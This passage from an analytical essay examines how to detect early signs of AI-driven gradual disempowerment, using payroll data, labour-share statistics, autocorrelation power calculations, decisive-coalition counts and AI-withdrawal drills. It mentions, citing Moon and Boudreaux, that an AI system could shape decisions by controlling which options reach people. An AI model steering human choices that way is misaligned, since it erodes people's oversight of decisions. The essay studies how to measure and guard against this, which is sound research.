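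But interest rates alone don't easily explain why the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, or why it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as descriptive facts, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

A broader statistic could miss such a change. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale found the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure remarkably steady over the 33 months from ChatGPT's release. The two findings can both be right because young workers hold a small share of all jobs. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the sample used by Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll research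 every month. Even if two thirds of them worked in exposed occupations, losing 11 per cent of those jobs would reduce total employment by only about half a per cent.

The labour share has a much longer record. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that it fell from 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000 to 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began. The share can fall while pay rises. Over the year to that quarter, hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent.

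A related measure divides employees' pay and benefits by all the income earned in the economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year on record with a share below half. The theory gives no reason to treat half as a threshold. Both measures describe how income is divided, and researchers would still have to show that AI is responsible and that people lose influence as a result.

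Data on AI use are the thinnest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw on four releases of the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts requests to Claude by the work task they relate to. The March 2025 release covers only Anthropic's consumer app, while the later ones add requests sent by businesses' software. A jump between the first and second releases could therefore reflect the change in coverage. Four uneven observations are also far too few to calculate a trend in autocorrelation.

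Democracy indices have longer records, but they rely heavily on experts' judgements. Experts seldom change a stable democracy's score much from one year to the next, so small fluctuations may reflect a new panel of experts or a revised questionnaire as much as politics. An analyst would need those fluctuations to measure recovery. An index can still show that a democracy has declined, but it may not give warning beforehand.

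Official figures can also come too late. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) argues that much of the change in work happens on digital platforms that conventional statistics do not cover. By the time the change appears in surveys, governments may be paying to train people in skills that employers have already replaced. Payroll data are available sooner, but they cover only people employed at the firms in the sample.

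### What twenty years of data can show

Suppose an institution that recovers at a rate of about 1 per year has 20 yearly observations, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.37. For n observations and an autocorrelation a, the standard error is roughly

√((1 − a²)/n)

which gives 0.21. Suppose the next 20 years give an autocorrelation of 0.6, which would mean that the institution now recovers about half as fast. The rise of 0.23 is barely larger than the uncertainty of the first estimate, and the second estimate is uncertain too. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a rise at least this large about 22 per cent of the time.

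An analyst would need about 190 observations in each period to detect such a rise about four times in five, using a test that gave a false alarm in 5 per cent of unchanged systems. At one observation a year, the two periods would span nearly four centuries.

More frequent sampling is one possible remedy. The next table uses the same kind of calculation to show how often chance would produce an apparent slowing of the same size in two 20-year periods.

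| Sampling | Observations in each period | How often chance produces such a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 20 | 22 per cent |
| Monthly | 240 | 14 per cent |
| Daily | 7,300 | 14 per cent |

Estimating how fast a system recovers requires observing its recoveries, and a system that takes about a year to recover can do so only about 20 times in 20 years. For such a system, monthly data help a little and daily data add almost nothing, because more frequent readings only show the same recoveries in more detail. Frequent sampling is useful mainly for systems that recover within days or weeks.

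The ADP record covers five and a half years. If employment in an occupation recovers from disturbances at a rate of 1 per year, even perfect daily data over that time would leave a standard error of about 0.6 on the estimated rate, so an analyst could not tell normal recovery from recovery half as fast. If employment recovered within about a month, each half of the record would have only 33 monthly observations, far short of the 190 needed.

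The labour share has 319 quarterly observations, which would be enough to detect a large change in a system that recovers within a few months. But only 15 of those quarters came after the release of ChatGPT. The earlier quarters can show what normal fluctuations looked like, though wars, recessions and changes in the law also affected them.

Policy shocks also make warnings harder to detect. A change in interest rates or a new tax affects an economy for years, which can raise autocorrelation even if the economy is not recovering from shocks more slowly. More persistent weather can have the same effect in a lake.

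One large shock can also distort an indicator twice, when it enters the rolling window and when it leaves. The lockdowns of spring 2020 pushed employment far from its usual level, which would raise the variance in any window that included them. They dropped out of a five-year window in spring 2025, so the variance would have fallen then even if the labour market had not changed. An observer might have mistaken that fall for growing stability while AI was spreading through offices.

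AI may itself change how much a series fluctuates. If automated trading or sudden model upgrades made shocks 40 per cent stronger, the variance would roughly double without any slowing of recovery, which would give a false alarm. A missed warning is more dangerous. If AI helped firms to smooth out supply problems and made shocks 30 per cent weaker, recovery could become half as fast while the variance stayed almost the same. Autocorrelation would still rise in that case, but it is hard to measure in short records.

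### How many alarms would be right

Even a detectable warning signal may be a poor guide to action. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 institutions, such as hospitals and government offices, and 5 per cent of them will shift into lasting dependence on AI. If the signal catches 70 per cent of these but also flags 30 per cent of the others, it will flag 320 institutions, of which only 35 will shift. These rates are invented, because nobody has recorded enough such shifts to measure them.

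The signal then flags 35 of the 50 institutions that will shift and 285 of the 950 that will not, so about 11 per cent of the 320 alarms are correct. Of the 680 institutions without an alarm, 15 will shift, or about 2 per cent.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if responding costs much less than the damage it could prevent. Suppose that acting early always prevents the shift. Without any signal, acting everywhere is worthwhile if the damage from a shift would be more than 20 times the cost of acting, and otherwise acting nowhere is better. With the signal, the threshold falls to about 9 times the cost where there is an alarm and rises to about 45 times where there is none.

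The signal therefore changes the decision only when the damage is between 9 and 45 times the cost of acting. If a hospital can protect its doctors' skills with a few hours of practice a month, it should probably do so without waiting for a signal. Shutting down a system that thousands of patients rely on would be hard to justify on an alarm with an 11 per cent chance of being right.

If the signal flagged only 5 per cent of the stable institutions, a much larger share of alarms, about 42 per cent, would be right. But that 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have to cover the whole monitoring period. If the regulator ran a yearly test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, about 40 per cent of stable institutions would set off at least one false alarm within ten years, assuming that errors were independent from year to year.

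Testing a signal on whole countries would be harder still. There are about 200 countries, so if 5 per cent shifted, researchers would have only ten shifts to study. If the signal caught seven of the ten, the estimated detection rate of 70 per cent would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A government trying to predict its own country's future would have a single case, so to use evidence from elsewhere it would have to assume that countries with different laws and economies respond to AI in much the same way.

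The dropout study found signs of slowing in 88.2 per cent of students who later dropped out. How useful these signs are as a warning depends on how often they also appear in students who finish.

### Measuring human influence

Instead of looking for slowing, researchers could measure what people fear losing. Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track the share of output that AI produces, counted separately from labour and capital. They would also track how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely read or watched material that is made by people, and how common close relationships with AI systems become.

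Proposed political measures include the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Legal complexity is easy to misread as a sign of AI influence because laws can also grow more complex without AI. The share of company decisions made by AI is a more direct measure, but firms do not normally publish it, and they have reason to describe a decision as human if a manager signed it. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website inspired by the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, collects indicators of this kind.

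Moon and Boudreaux approach the problem through social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They focus on decisive coalitions, the groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI systems take over two seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. The people still have a majority, but they can now outvote the AI systems only if all three agree.

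This measure can detect a loss of influence while people still appear to be in charge. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking it over time and setting a minimum human presence for important decisions. They also identify an end state in which one fixed coalition decides everything. That state describes a complete loss of influence, but it does not show when recovery first becomes unlikely, which may be much earlier.

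Counting seats can also miss other kinds of influence. Moon and Boudreaux warn that an AI system could shape decisions by controlling which options reach people. The count can also mislead when an official approves whatever the system recommends. A record of how often officials reject the recommendations, and what happens when they do, would be a better measure of their influence than the number of officials.

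These measures show how much influence people have now. In a system with a fold, that influence, like water clarity in a lake, may change little until shortly before the shift. The measures would still be valuable if there is no fold, because the danger would then be a steady loss of influence, which people would have time to respond to.

### Taking AI away

Temporarily withdrawing AI is the closest equivalent to disturbing a lake and timing its recovery. Krakauer defines competence as how well people perform without the tool, so outages and planned drills are opportunities to measure it. Suppose a bank's fraud team works without its AI system for three days every six months. The team takes half a day to return to its usual accuracy in the first drill and two days in the fourth. It is becoming less resilient, even if its results on ordinary days look fine.

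A drill avoids some of the problems with statistical signals. The researchers know when the disturbance began and how large it was, and do not need decades of data, but they do need enough cases. In the Polish study of endoscopists, the detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points. A clinic that performed 100 colonoscopies a week would measure its weekly detection rate with a standard error of about four points. It could detect a loss of this size over several months but could not follow the doctors' recovery from week to week.

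Drills would probably also improve the skills they measure. In simulations by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures raised human skill 2.7-fold because people had to practise. The size of this effect depends on the model's assumptions, but the direction is plausible, so drills are attractive even if nobody uses the results as a warning. The main difficulty is running them safely, since a hospital can test doctors on recorded cases, but a government cannot switch off its tax or benefits system to find out whether officials could still run it.

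### Comparing institutions

Averaging across many institutions can make up for short records. If 100 similar hospitals each supplied 20 yearly observations, the standard error of their average autocorrelation would be about 0.02, compared with 0.21 for a single hospital. A rise from 0.37 to 0.6 would then be easy to detect.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but hospitals that depend on the same few AI models get the same upgrades and outages at the same time, so their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of just 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.09, and the rise would be barely detectable. Relying on the same models would also make the hospitals more likely to shift together, so the rest might get little warning from the first few.

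Researchers could also compare institutions that use a lot of AI with others that use little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out several problems with such comparisons. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so a difference in hiring may predate adoption. Measures of adoption are often poor. Firms without AI may already be hiring fewer people because they expect to adopt it. Adoption at one firm can also affect its competitors, which makes them a poor control group. A health service could avoid the problem of self-selection by introducing a tool in stages and choosing at random which hospitals get it first.

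### Tracking the feedbacks

Tracking the strength of the feedbacks directly would provide the most relevant evidence on the argument for a point of no return. For example, officials could record how many people challenge automated decisions, how many succeed and how long it takes. If a smaller share of challenges succeeded as AI spread, even though they were just as well founded, the corrective feedback would be weakening. Researchers could also record strikes in occupations whose work AI can do, or how quickly regulators respond to a reported harm.

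Some feedbacks may begin in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies signs of disempowerment in real use of AI models. It distinguishes these from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests how one could lead to the other. People working with AI might produce work that departs from human values and still outcompete people working alone. Such work could then dominate parts of the economy and culture. To test this, researchers would have to follow what happens to the work after the conversation ends.

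The Stanford dashboard already tracks part of one feedback loop, in which people train less for work that AI may take over and employers then automate sooner. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the employment gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, so the dashboard tracks the supply of people who would otherwise become experienced workers.

A fall in that supply would show up only slowly in total employment. Suppose people stay in a profession for 40 years and the number joining each year drops permanently by 20 per cent. The profession then shrinks by only half a per cent of its original size each year. After ten years it is 5 per cent smaller, but it has 20 per cent fewer people in their first decade of work. Someone watching recruitment would notice the change within a year or two.

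The dashboard's July 2026 update showed that since November 2022, early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by 4.5 per cent a year for women and 2.5 per cent for men. In the least exposed fifth, it had grown by 1.3 per cent a year for women and 2.7 per cent for men. Employment had fallen among young software developers and customer service workers but grown among older workers in the same occupations. It had also grown among young home health aides.

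These figures are more useful than a trend in autocorrelation, because a government can see which workers they concern and ask employers why they are hiring fewer of them. But the dashboard does not track the other half of the loop, in which firms that hire fewer beginners may later find skilled people scarce and automate more. It also cannot separate AI from other causes. Over the latest year, early-career employment of women also fell by 3.6 per cent in the least exposed occupations, where AI is an unlikely explanation.
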